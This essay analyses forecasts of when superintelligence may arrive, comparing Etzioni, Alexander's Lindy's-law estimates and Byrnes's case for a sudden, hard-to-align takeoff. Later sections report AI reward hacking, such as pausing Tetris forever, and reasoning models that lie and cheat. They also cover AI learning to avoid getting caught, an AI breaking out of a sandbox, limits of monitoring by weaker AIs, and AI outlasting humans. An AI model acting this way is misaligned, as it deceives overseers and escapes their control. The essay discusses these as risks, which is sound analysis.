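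In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell replied to Ng that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas the world is already putting enormous resources into making AI more capable. He offered a closer comparison: a plan to move humanity to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe, drink or eat there. Some work also helps only if people do it early. A commenter on *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a critique of a later Etzioni article, gives the example of finding out which lines of AI research are most likely to lead to an AGI that people can control. That knowledge is most useful before the field has committed to one of them.

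Muehlhauser wrote in a World Economic Forum article that he and Bostrom both expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. They still wanted more safety research to start immediately, because they thought the research and the coordination between countries and companies would take several decades.

Whether they were right to hurry depends on how long the safety work takes. Suppose a fellow in 2016 was certain superintelligence would not arrive before 2041, and thought it equally likely to arrive at any time in the 50 years after that. The table gives the chance that it arrives before the work is finished.

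| Work starts in | If the work takes 10 years | If the work takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0% | 10% |
| 2026 | 0% | 30% |
| 2041 | 20% | 60% |

If the work takes ten years or less, Etzioni and Ng lost nothing by waiting in 2016. But if it takes 30 years, waiting a decade triples the chance of being too late, even for someone who agrees with Etzioni about the date. Muehlhauser did not prove that the work would take decades. He allowed that the problem might turn out to be manageable, like the damage to the ozone layer, which became manageable after countries agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible.

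Etzioni later argued that we could safely wait for warning signs that human-level AI was approaching. His 2020 article, which *Response to Oren Etzioni* reprints in full, listed these signs, which he called "canaries": AI that frames its own learning problems, cars that drive as well as people, AI doctors, and a voice assistant that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic. Until one of them appeared, he wrote, Ng was "entirely correct". Afterwards there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do.

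The critique replies that a sign that AGI is close cannot also guarantee plenty of time, and compares Etzioni's plan to funding disease control only after an outbreak has begun. Chatbots passed the conversation test within about three years of his article. If AI able to replace the best human AI researchers arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, that warning sign will have given about five years' notice, which is too little even for the ten-year programme in the table.

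### The 25-year line seen from 2026

No fellow in Etzioni's survey expected superintelligence within ten years, and it had not appeared by March 2026, so the group was right about the first decade. It is too early to judge the other answers, and the 25 years in the survey end in 2041.

Many people who build AI now expect it to surpass human intelligence well before 2041. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some rivals of Altman, the head of OpenAI, expect this even sooner than he does. MIRI's estimate has also moved earlier since Muehlhauser wrote. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) says the institute would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. The early start Muehlhauser wanted now looks barely early enough. If the work takes 30 years, an effort begun in 2014 would finish in 2044,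 about when MIRI's two decades end.

The 54 fellows who answered "more than 25 years", meaning after 2041, could still be right. The large survey that RAND cites has a median of 2047. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander keeps some probability for dates after 2045, partly in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything". But it is now hard to call 2041 the edge of the foreseeable future. LLMs routinely read a chapter of a book and answer questions about it, as a ten-year-old can, which was Etzioni's example in 2016 of what no program could do.

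### From "not soon" to "not dangerous"

Etzioni was right that a distant date for superintelligence matters. It lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 2041, and if preparation is quick, it is a good reason to work first on AI's effects on jobs and its use in weapons. But of the four answers in his survey, only "never" rules out eventual danger from superintelligence. Respondents who chose "more than 25 years" expected superintelligence later, but could hold any view of how dangerous it would be.

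Doubters who expect a delay still need a separate argument about what would happen after it. *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* is by a blogger who had stopped being a "doomer", largely because he thinks AGI will be a completely different type of thing from an LLM. A reader told him that he was still a doomer, only with longer timelines. He had good reasons to expect a delay, but he admitted that he had no firm proof that AGI would be no more dangerous than a human psychopath. He also accepted that a mind that thinks extremely fast would have a big advantage over people.

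In *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, a lecture given a year after the survey, Etzioni (2017) argued that intelligence and autonomy are separate, and that the danger comes from autonomy. AlphaGo played Go brilliantly but could not decide to play anything else. A computer virus has almost no intelligence but can do enormous damage because it copies itself from machine to machine. On this view, even a very intelligent system could be safe, whenever it arrived, if people limited what it could do on its own.

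But autonomy is useful, so companies have strong reasons to supply it. The agents that now work on software for hours without help have much more autonomy than AlphaGo had. An example in Etzioni's lecture also supports his critics. He imagined telling a digital assistant to free up space on his hard drive and finding that it had deleted a dataset that took years to assemble. The assistant was obedient and had no malice, but his instruction left out most of what he cared about. Dafoe and Russell feared the same kind of error in a system more intelligent than the people who set its objectives. Etzioni proposed an off switch that no AI could disable, and regulation of AI's applications rather than of research.

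Etzioni still thinks that people can keep AI under control. Early in 2026 he told GeekWire that AI agents were powerful but "still tools", and not yet reliable. That autumn he debated Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who is far more worried. Etzioni (2026) reports in *Etzioni on AI* that they disagreed about whether to blame rogue AI or human error when AI broke out of a sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment, at OpenAI that summer. They agreed that companies cannot regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need.

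## Scott Alexander's estimate of the wait for a new approach

Etzioni thought the missing methods would take decades to find. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, grants for the sake of argument that LLMs will never become AGI and tries to estimate how soon something else could.

Alexander thinks the wait depends on how different the new approach has to be. He lists the main discoveries that led to today's LLMs: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (an early network with several layers) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the network design behind LLMs) in 2017, chatbots in 2022, and models that reason at length before answering in 2024. He then asks where in this history the path to AGI would diverge. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, two prominent critics of LLMs, both think the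 field went wrong with the transformer. LeCun thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning, so the missing discovery might be about as big as the transformer. Marcus expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else, which might take a discovery closer in size to deep learning itself.

### Where "three to five years" comes from

For the waiting times, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. Here the "something" is the gap between two breakthroughs. He gives no formula, but his figures follow from a simple one. If the last breakthrough came *a* years ago, the chance that the next one is more than *t* years away is

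P(wait > *t*) = *a* / (*a* + *t*)

One way to derive this is to assume that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between the last breakthrough and the next. The chance that less than a tenth of the gap has passed is then a tenth, and likewise for any other fraction. The wait will exceed *t* years only if the *a* years already gone are less than *a*/(*a* + *t*) of the whole gap, and the chance of that is *a*/(*a* + *t*). The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott popularised this argument. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) sets it out and then criticises it. An earlier critique by Caves quotes Gott's reasoning at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the Wall was eight years old. There was an even chance that between a quarter and three quarters of the Wall's life had passed, in which case it would last between about 3 and 24 more years, and it fell after 20.

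The other derivation, in *The Lindy Effect* (2023) by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, starts from ignorance about how often breakthroughs happen. Suppose they have a fixed chance *k* of happening per year, and every value of *k* from zero to some maximum *K* seems equally likely. The chance of going *T* years without a breakthrough is then the average of e^(−*kT*) over those values, which is (1 − e^(−*KT*)) / (*KT*). For large *T*, this is very close to 1/(*KT*). Dividing the chance for *a* + *t* years by the chance for *a* years gives *a*/(*a* + *t*) again. The expected wait grows because each year without a breakthrough is evidence that breakthroughs are rare.

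In 2026 the transformer was nine years old and modern deep learning sixteen. Setting the formula to three quarters, a half, a quarter and a tenth gives these waits:

| Chance that the breakthrough has come | As big as the transformer | As big as deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 years (2029) | 5 years (2031) |
| 50% | 9 years (2035) | 16 years (2042) |
| 75% | 27 years (2053) | 48 years (2074) |
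| 90% | 81 years (2107) | 144 years (2170) |

Alexander argues that even someone who is sure LLMs will fail should give a 25% chance to a breakthrough to a new approach within three to five years, which is about as long as people who believe in LLMs expect AGI to take. On this estimate, doubting LLMs doesn't justify putting the risk off to "some vague indefinite future".

### Long waits remain likely too

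That comparison favours his conclusion because it sets an early date for doubters against a typical date for believers. At the median, doubters expect to wait 9 or 16 years and believers 3 to 5, so doubt adds 4 to 13 years to the expected wait. That delay is too short to justify ignoring the danger, but long enough to affect what people should do first.

Alexander hardly discusses the lower rows of the table. He mentions that the law has a "heavy tail", but only to explain why the 25% point is not half the median. Under the same law, there is a one-in-four chance that a breakthrough as big as deep learning takes more than 48 years, and a one-in-ten chance that it takes more than 144. Ord points out that the mean wait is infinite. A doubter who expects no AGI in her lifetime could therefore use Alexander's rule to show that her view is reasonable, as long as she doesn't hold it with much confidence.

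Alexander's list contains one such wait. If someone had applied the rule in 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, it would have given a median date of 1985 for the next item on the list, which came in 2010. The rule gave a wait at least that long a probability of 9/43, or 21%, so the result was unlikely but hardly refutes the rule.

The less we know about the search, the more seriously we should take any row. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an earlier post about whether AI progress will level off, Alexander recommends Lindy's law for "conditions of true ignorance" and says that anyone who understands the process should model it instead. Caves is stricter and would use Gott's rule only when a phenomenon has no identifiable timescale. He argues that once we know how old something is, the Copernican argument (that we do not observe things at a special time)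 gives no information about its future, so the prediction depends entirely on what we believed beforehand about how long such things last.

Caves gives an example of how Gott's rule can mislead. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox had not won baseball's World Series since 1917. The rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005, while assuming that every major-league club had an equal chance each year gave 26%. They won in 2005. One win proves little, but the second estimate was better founded because it used a relevant fact, the number of teams.

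Far more people are looking for new AI methods now than in 1976. Alexander considers the objection that the easy discoveries may be gone, and replies that growth in the number of researchers usually offsets this. That growth has been exceptional in AI, and AI systems are starting to help with the research. He therefore expects breakthroughs sooner than Lindy's law suggests and calls the law "a useful upper bound" on the wait.

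Ord's mathematics shows how much this matters. The chance of waiting longer than *t* years becomes *a*/(*a* + *t*) raised to a power, which is 1 if the yearly chance of a breakthrough is steady. The power is 2 if that chance rises in proportion to the time since the last breakthrough, and ½ if it falls with the square root of that time. For a breakthrough as big as the transformer, the waits would be:

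| Yearly chance of a breakthrough | 25% point | Median | 90% point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 7 years | 27 years | 891 years |
| Steady | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
| Rising | 1.4 years | 3.7 years | 19 years |

If Alexander is right about researchers, the bottom row applies, and most of the very long waits disappear. If new ideas are getting harder to find faster than the field is growing, the top row applies, and his "upper bound" is too low. The choice of row changes the 25% point much less than the 90% point, so his claim that a breakthrough could come soon is safer than any claim about when it must come.

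### Which breakthrough, and how many?

The estimate depends as much on the starting date as on the formula. Counting from the reasoning models of 2024 gives a 25% chance of something equally important within eight months, while counting from the start of AI research in 1956 extends that period to more than 23 years. Alexander's starting dates of 2017 and 2010 fairly reflect what LeCun and Marcus say is missing, but someone who thinks the field has been wrong since its first neural networks would have to count from the 1950s.

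Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, had already tried counting from 1956. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), he applied a similar rule to AGI itself and got a 20% chance that it would arrive by 2036. He rejected the result because the rule gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the field's first year. With more plausible assumptions, his central estimate was 8%, within a plausible range of 1% to 18%. Alexander's version has a similar flaw, because a year after the transformer appeared, it would have given a 50% chance of another discovery just as big within a year. The flaw matters less nine years on, but it is a reason to treat the 25% as somewhat too high.

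Davidson made these estimates before ChatGPT and deliberately ignored how close AI seemed to be to AGI, so they can't be used now to predict when AGI will arrive. They do support Alexander in one respect, because the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 rose by a factor of two to four when Davidson measured effort by researchers' time or computing power rather than calendar years.

AGI may also need more than one breakthrough. If two discoveries as big as the transformer must come one after the other, at the same steady but unknown rate, the chance of having both within *t* years is [*t*/(*a* + *t*)]². That chance is only about 6% within three years, and it doesn't reach 25% until nine years or 50% until almost 22. But some of the necessary discoveries may already have been made without anyone knowing they were the right ones. Davidson found that requiring several achievements in sequence mainly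 lowered the chance of success in a field's first decades and hardly changed his estimate for 2036.

The next big breakthrough might also be the wrong one for AGI. The transformer made LLMs possible, but an equally important breakthrough could improve robots or cut the cost of training without supplying what LLMs lack. If only half of such breakthroughs would supply it, the 25% chance within three years falls to about 12.5%, or 14% if we allow for a second breakthrough in the same three years. The median wait doubles, to 18 years for a breakthrough as big as the transformer and 32 for one as big as deep learning.

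Finally, a new method must be developed into a working system. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years. Alexander replies that developers spent most of that time scaling up, and that the computing power now exists. This matters more for how dangerous the new method would be than for when it arrives. But computing power may not have been the only cause of the delay. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, notes that the first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value, though it then improves very quickly. Researchers would still need time to notice which of many promising ideas deserved a billion-dollar training run.

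These corrections also affect the earlier calculation for 2040. Lindy's law gives the chance that a new method arrives in the 14 years to 2040, and the doubter can use that chance to divide the 0.4 of probability taken from deep learning.

| Assumption | Share going to another route | Total if the other route carries 10% risk | Total if it carries 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the doubt | – | 8.2% | 10.2% |
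| Breakthrough as big as the transformer, which always suffices | 61% | 6.8% | 11.2% |
| Breakthrough as big as deep learning, which suffices half the time | 30% | 5.7% | 8.9% |

Alexander's figures therefore don't show that the doubter should worry as much as before unless the new kind of AI is more dangerous than LLMs. Even then, the total could be higher or lower than before. The table leaves out any lag between the method and AGI, and including one would lower the shares further.

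### Rutherford, Szilard and sudden advances

Waiting-time rules treat breakthroughs as random events, but experts might be able to see one coming. The best-known case against relying on their foresight comes from nuclear physics. In a speech on 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed hopes of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in London and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. His idea is traditionally dated to the next day, though the exact timing is uncertain. Dafoe and Russell used the story against Etzioni, arguing that it is better to anticipate human ingenuity than to underestimate it.

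The details make it an even closer parallel to doubt about deep learning. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, Rutherford's talk was about breaking up nuclei with accelerated protons. His scepticism about that method, the one he knew best, has held up well, but he was wrong about the prospects for nuclear energy. Nuclear power and nuclear weapons came from neutrons, which the newspaper report of his talk mentioned only briefly.

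But when Szilard patented the idea in 1934, scientists still did not know which elements would sustain a chain reaction, according to the Nuclear Museum. They did not discover that uranium could split until the end of 1938. The first self-sustaining reaction followed in December 1942, nine years after the "moonshine" speech, and the first bomb in 1945. If AI followed the same course, a new idea in 2027 would produce AGI in the late 2030s. People also retell this story because the expert was proved wrong so quickly, and they rarely retell cases in which a sceptic was right for fifty years.

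AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, avoids part of that problem by searching more systematically. It looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends, such as the height of buildings and the power of explosives, and measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it was. If a measure had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 in five years, that would be 100 years' progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

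The researchers found that 63 events caused 88 jumps of at least ten years, spread over 20 of the trends. Only ten events, including the development of nuclear weapons, produced a jump of more than a century that stood out clearly from the earlier trend. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump of about seven thousand years.

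AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so these counts overstate how common jumps are. Even in these trends, a large, clear jump happened only about once in a thousand years per trend. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately reports big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, with a guess that about four would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

The study provides less evidence about how soon a new method will arrive, because a new method need not cause a jump. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that convinced much of the field to adopt deep learning, was only a few years ahead of the previous trend. Computer chess never jumped ten years or more ahead of its trend between 1984 and 2018. The rarity of jumps is therefore a reason to doubt that AGI will appear overnight when someone finds the next paradigm, but not a reason to expect a long wait for that paradigm.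 Even so, two trends are very little evidence about AI.

### Would a new method start where LLMs stop?

Alexander also makes an argument that would render the wait almost irrelevant. He says companies have no reason to risk a new method while scaling LLMs still works. If scaling stalls, he says, they will spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already have, one will work, and progress will continue at the same rate from where LLMs stopped. The best forecast would then be to extend the LLM trend, even for someone sure that LLMs themselves will stall.

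This fits awkwardly with his use of Lindy's law. If few people have looked seriously for an alternative since 2017, the lack of one is weak evidence of how hard it is to find, and nine years is the wrong number to put into the formula. The wait after a stall could be much shorter than the table suggests, or the search could turn out to be hard once people take it seriously. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten disputes that the search has been neglected, arguing that companies racing to build AGI are probably already working on every available approach. If so, the years since 2017 are evidence that an alternative is hard to find, but a stall would release less new effort than Alexander expects.

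The history of other technologies supports a weaker version of his claim. New methods often replace exhausted ones. Alexander's example in the earlier post is the airspeed record, which propellers and then several generations of jet engines pushed up. But the record then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody was willing to pay for the next method. In a more extreme case, nobody built anything taller than the tallest Egyptian pyramid for nearly four thousand years (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). AI companies have far more reason to continue than the builders of tall monuments did, but there may be no workable idea for them to pay for.

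New methods also do not always start at the level the old ones had reached. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1858, took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. The cable failed within about a month, and a lasting replacement took eight years. Aeroplanes were at first about as fast as ocean liners but could not fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. By the time one could, in 1919, it flew about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Someone tracking only the record for crossing the Atlantic would have seen no change for years and then a sudden leap.

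"At the same rate" is the weakest part of the claim. Grace found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She warns that this was a quick observation that needs checking. In one sharp change, after the discovery of a new family of superconductors in the 1980s, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose about 14 times as fast as before. Extending the LLM trend would predict too late a date if a new AI method brought a similar change, or too early a date if companies had to search for a decade first.

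## Steven Byrnes's argument that a different kind of AI would be more dangerous

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now researches AI safety at the Astera Institute, expects the next method to bring a much sharper change than that. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he says LLMs will never become AGI, whatever developers add to them. He doubts LLMs as strongly as LeCun and Marcus do, yet he puts the probability of doom at about 90% because he thinks the AI that comes after LLMs will be much more dangerous.

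"Foom" is an old nickname for a takeoff in which an unimpressive system becomes superintelligent within days, weeks or months. Ten or twenty years ago, people who feared AI often imagined a small team setting this off with very little computing power. Byrnes still thinks this picture is mostly right. He estimates that over 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance now think LLMs are on a smooth path to superintelligence, and he says that many of them laugh at the older picture.

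### The brain as proof that a better method exists

Byrnes sets a high bar for AGI. It should be able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human intervention. People do such things without help from any other kind of intelligence, so some algorithm can do them.

He thinks this algorithm is fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which is small, and because evolution changed the design little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. In his view, the algorithm runs mostly in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which has about 100 million repeating units and starts out with almost no knowledge. People with this same brain design later learned to farm, do science and build rockets, which nobody needed to do on the African savannah. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories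 about how the cortex works, and nobody has turned one into software that can do what a cortex does. Byrnes concludes that there is a very powerful learning method that nobody has found yet.

He also expects the method to be general in a way that LLMs are not. To use AI for a new job, such as controlling an unfamiliar robot, companies now collect data and train a model for it. Many believers in LLMs expect AI to take over that work. Byrnes expects the work to become unnecessary, because the AI would learn new jobs as people do. A person operating a new robot by remote control improves within hours, using the brain they already have.

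The brain proves that human-level intelligence is possible without the enormous amount of text used to train an LLM. It is weaker evidence that the method is simple or that engineers will find it soon. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* pointed out that even if the relevant part of the genome is only about a megabyte, people may take a long time to work out what it does.

### Why the new method would look weak until late

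Byrnes next argues that LLMs get their abilities by copying what people wrote. An LLM is trained to predict text, and it then produces the words it predicts. People learn differently. Someone who hears a sentence may come to expect it, but does not automatically start saying it.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, also from June 2025, Byrnes uses invented figures for a hard mathematical proof to illustrate how much this imitation contributes. An untrained network might have a 10^−50 chance of writing a correct proof. Training on human text might raise the chance to 0.1%, training on people's ratings of its answers to 1%, and reinforcement learning to 30%. The chance doubles about 164 times in all, and training on human text accounts for 156 of those doublings, or 95%. Reinforcement learning turns a nearly useless prover into a good one, but most of the improvement, measured in doublings, comes from imitating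 people.

Imitation makes an AI useful quickly, but Byrnes thinks it also limits the AI to roughly what people already know. A brain-like system would have neither that early advantage nor that limit. He compares such a system to AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go only by playing against itself. He says reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, and going far beyond it took very little more. He also points to Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created without a grammatical language to copy.

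LLMs make the early stage of a new method harder to notice, because the method will attract little money or attention until it can do something LLMs can't, and LLMs can already do a great deal. Byrnes argues that by then it will have overcome nearly every obstacle to superintelligence, since it will have to use language and solve unfamiliar problems. Developers could then make it larger and faster, and run many copies that share what they learn.

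He offers these estimates, and says openly that they are guesses:

| Quantity | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| Computing power to train human-level AI from scratch | About one gaming graphics card |
| Research needed to get from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence | 0–30 person-years |
| Time that step would take | 0–2 years |
| Arrival of the new kind of AI | Probably 5–25 years from 2025 |

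Byrnes reads *AI 2027* as assuming millions of person-years for the step he thinks might take 30 person-years. At the low end of his range, a single training run could take a system from obscurity to superintelligence within about a week.

The fast takeoff Byrnes expects does not depend on AI improving itself, either. He uses a formula from Bostrom, in which the speed of improvement equals the effort people or machines put in, divided by how hard improvement is. *AI 2027* predicts a fast takeoff because AIs doing research increase the effort faster than improvement gets harder. Byrnes expects one because he thinks improvement will be easy over this range of capability, so ordinary effort will be enough.

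Byrnes's dates are less unusual, since his range of 2030 to 2050 mostly overlaps with the dates implied by Alexander's median waits. He notes that LLMs went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and that the need to build huge data centres or train thousands of specialists won't delay the next method.

### Compute overhang

LLM developers have had to raise money, buy chips and build data centres for each large step up, which has given everyone else time to see what was coming. A compute overhang removes that delay, because the hardware for the next steps already exists when the method arrives.

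Byrnes thinks that training human-level AI will take about a thousandth of the computing power used to train GPT-4. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, so human-level AI would take about 2 × 10^22. An H100, a chip common in AI data centres, can do about 10^15 operations a second, so ten of them would need about 23 days at full speed. This roughly matches Byrnes's own estimate of a couple of weeks on ten such chips, or perhaps many months on one gaming card. A commenter estimated that 3 × 10^23 operations would cost about $200,000 in 2025, which would put the cost of this training run at about $13,000.

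Byrnes expects the overhang to grow once a single system works, because the world will by then have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of AIs that each think as well and as fast as a person. He thinks that with so many copies, AI could survive without humans almost as soon as AGI exists. He uses this to argue against the common reassurance that an AI would not kill the people who run its power stations and chip factories.

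The companies now scaling up LLMs add to this stock of chips every year. If LLMs disappoint, the chips will still work, and a collapse in demand would make them cheap to rent. So even if the investment in LLMs is a mistake, its failure would not necessarily leave the next method short of hardware.

The overhang matters less if the new method is inefficient at first. If its first useful version needed every chip a large company owned, little computing power would be left for making it bigger.

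### Less warning, and rules aimed at the wrong place

Most of today's warning signs come from tests of LLMs. METR's time horizons can show that LLM agents are getting better at long tasks, but they can't show that a little-known system is close to a breakthrough if it can't yet do any of those tasks. Byrnes compares this to watching aeroplanes for signs of space travel. Inventing a heat shield for a rocket is real progress, but it doesn't make aeroplanes fly any better.

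Byrnes doesn't expect the new AI to be in wide use before it becomes superintelligent. If training is cheap, its developers will not need early revenue, and their engineers will have more important work than turning a weak version into a product. One commenter hoped that such systems would learn poorly at first, so that people could watch them improve and take the danger seriously. Byrnes's estimates allow for such a stage, but it would last at most two years and few people would see it.

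Rules could miss the new AI for the same reason. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Byrnes's estimate for human-level AI is 500 times lower. He thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once they knew the method, so knowing where all the giant data centres are and what they run would help governments only slightly.

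Governments would instead have to restrict small experiments and the publication of ideas and code, which Byrnes thinks is so unlikely that he calls discussing it a waste of time. He also worries that campaigns against LLMs could help researchers who are trying to replace LLMs. These researchers can tell campaigners that they dislike LLMs too and present their work as making AI more "robust" or "controllable", and he believes most of them mean it.

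### Why alignment would be harder

Speed would matter less if the new AI were friendly towards people. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes accepts that today's LLMs are mostly nice and that their niceness is probably not an act. His reason is that they copy human writing, in which people who behave kindly are not usually plotting something. But he thinks reinforcement learning is gradually making them less nice, because it rewards a model for succeeding regardless of how, and he cites reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier models.

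A brain-like AI would get its wants from a reward function, the part of the program that scores events as good or bad, rather than by copying people's values. In Byrnes's example, someone without social instincts sees a man queue for ice cream. The observer learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but will join the queue only if he already wants some. Similarly, a brain-like AI could learn a great deal about what people want without caring whether they get it, and that knowledge would make it better at manipulating them.

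So the AI's safety depends on its reward function, and Byrnes says nobody knows how to write a safe one. Programs trained by reinforcement learning often find ways to score well that their designers never intended. One learned to pause Tetris for ever so that it could not lose. Penalising bad behaviour does not solve the problem, because the AI might learn only to avoid getting caught, and Byrnes expects that it would.

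An AI that never stops learning creates two more difficulties. It will keep changing after its developers have tested it, and its motives may change too. It would also be hard to check using weaker, trusted AIs, as people hope to do with stronger ones. If the stronger AI has spent six months building a company, a checker can't judge one of its decisions without learning most of what it has learned in that time, so checking even a small sample of decisions would take almost as much work as redoing them all.

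Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, agrees that the two kinds of AI could differ greatly in how hard they are to align. But he expects many current techniques to carry over, including training on human feedback, methods for seeing what happens inside a network, and "control", which limits the harm an untrustworthy AI can do. Byrnes replies that human feedback works for LLMs because it gently adjusts behaviour they have already learned from text. If it had to create all of an AI's behaviour, he argues, the AI would find and exploit the mistakes in people's ratings. This is plausible, and LLMs already do a weaker version of it when developers train them too hard on such ratings. But nobody has built the kind of AI he describes, so his much stronger claim that it would secretly plot against people by default rests on theory.

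### Would a brain-like AI be kind?

Many people are kind, and they have brains, so a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* suggested that developers could make an AI kind for the same reasons. The commenter proposed building many copies of a very intelligent and unusually kind human mind.

Byrnes replies in his second post that the brain's learning method and its social drives are separate, since psychopaths can learn about other people perfectly well. He thinks kindness comes from a reward function built into older parts of the brain, the hypothalamus and brainstem. He guesses that the part of that function responsible for compassion and following norms would take dozens to hundreds of lines of code. His own research aims to work out those lines.

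Byrnes's reply is less gloomy than it sounds. Humans show that a solution exists, and programmers could choose an AI's reward function directly, whereas evolution could shape what people want only through their genes. This is one reason Byrnes thinks alignment is easier than Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, believes it to be.

If researchers work out the social drives before the learning method, brain-like AI could be safer than an LLM trained mainly to succeed at tasks. But they have a financial incentive to find the learning method first, since a better one would be worth a fortune even without the social drives.

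### Would someone have found it already?

AI companies have spent many billions of dollars looking for better methods, which suggests that a dramatically better one is not easy to find. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely go undiscovered for years after they become possible. He offers a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases, but relies more on a comparison with the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had not proved it when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize, but he argued that the proof might turn out to be elegant.

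Byrnes also predicted that LLMs would help to find the next kind of AI only as ordinary research tools do, like programming libraries and Google. LLMs have since produced new mathematics, including a result on the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In the discussion of *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, a post from the summer of 2026, he replies that mathematicians could quickly understand such results with ideas they already had, whereas number theorists spent 200 years building a new body of ideas. That distinction is fair, but a search engine cannot produce such a result. And if the next method is as simple as Byrnes expects, finding it might not require as many new ideas as number theorists developed in those 200 years.

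Byrnes says that if LLMs find the next method, the world after the discovery will be just as dangerous. He may be right, but the world before the discovery would be different, because the companies with the best LLMs would probably make it. Those companies have more to lose, and more people watching them, than an unknown group with ten chips.

Another commenter doubted that much remains to be found. Researchers have designed several alternatives to the transformer, including Mamba and xLSTM, and these roughly match it without clearly beating it. This could mean that all good learning methods perform about equally well and that further gains come from scale. But a third commenter replied that developers train all of these networks to predict text, so the limit they share may come from that approach. Byrnes notes that the transformer was a big improvement on the design it replaced, and that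 its advantage grew with scale. The failure of newer designs to clearly beat the transformer is good evidence that rearranging an LLM won't bring easy gains, but only weak evidence about methods that learn in another way.

A reader of the same post drew the opposite lesson from doubt about LLMs. He argued that if LLMs fail, nothing suggests a much better method will turn up within five or ten years, since neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its algorithm. He called this "a big sigh of relief". One commenter replied that experiments using as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime have only recently become cheap. Such an experiment cost about $200,000 in 2025 and will perhaps cost $30,000 by 2030, so many more groups will be able to try. The commenter thought this argument alone could not justify putting the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25%.

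Byrnes doubts that the new AI will arrive before 2030, so he could share some of the relief about the next few years, but he objects to extending that relief to the next few decades. He says that even if AGI were certain to take 25 years, he would be more likely to die from it than from all other causes combined.

### Greenblatt's case for a slower takeoff

In the most detailed reply to the first post, Greenblatt expects weak versions of any new method to come before the complete one, and developers to combine them with LLMs. Abilities would then rise more gradually, and the first useful versions would need enormous computing power. He thinks someone with a large computing cluster would have used the method to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

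He also argues that a simple idea can take a long time to develop. Researchers needed many years to develop the core of modern LLMs, even though a 30-page guide could explain it.

AlphaZero's record is weaker evidence for Byrnes's argument than it first appears. Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled human player, about 2 standard deviations above the median, to a strongly superhuman one, 7.5 above it, takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power. For AI that matches the best humans across many kinds of work, he expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, the same gain of 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times as much.

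Whether that would be slow depends on the overhang. If human-level AI needs one gaming card, someone with access to 40,000 of them could make the whole climb at once, and the largest AI companies have more chips than that. If it first needs a company's entire stock, nobody has 40,000 times as many chips, and the climb must wait for new chips or better algorithms. Much of the disagreement about speed is therefore about how efficient the method is when it first works. Rules for data centres would also be much more useful in Greenblatt's version, because they would cover the first dangerous systems.

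Byrnes doubts that adding imitation would make progress more gradual. He argues that a student who automatically repeated whatever her teacher said would learn less. He compares LLMs to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, which played fairly well until a better method overtook them. Greenblatt answered that, on this analogy, LLMs would be doing a large share of human work before the new method beat them, so superintelligence would hardly come as a surprise. Events since 2025 support Greenblatt on this point. LLM agents already do a good deal of research inside AI companies, so any new method will arrive when people are already paying close attention to AI, even if they are focused on the wrong kind.

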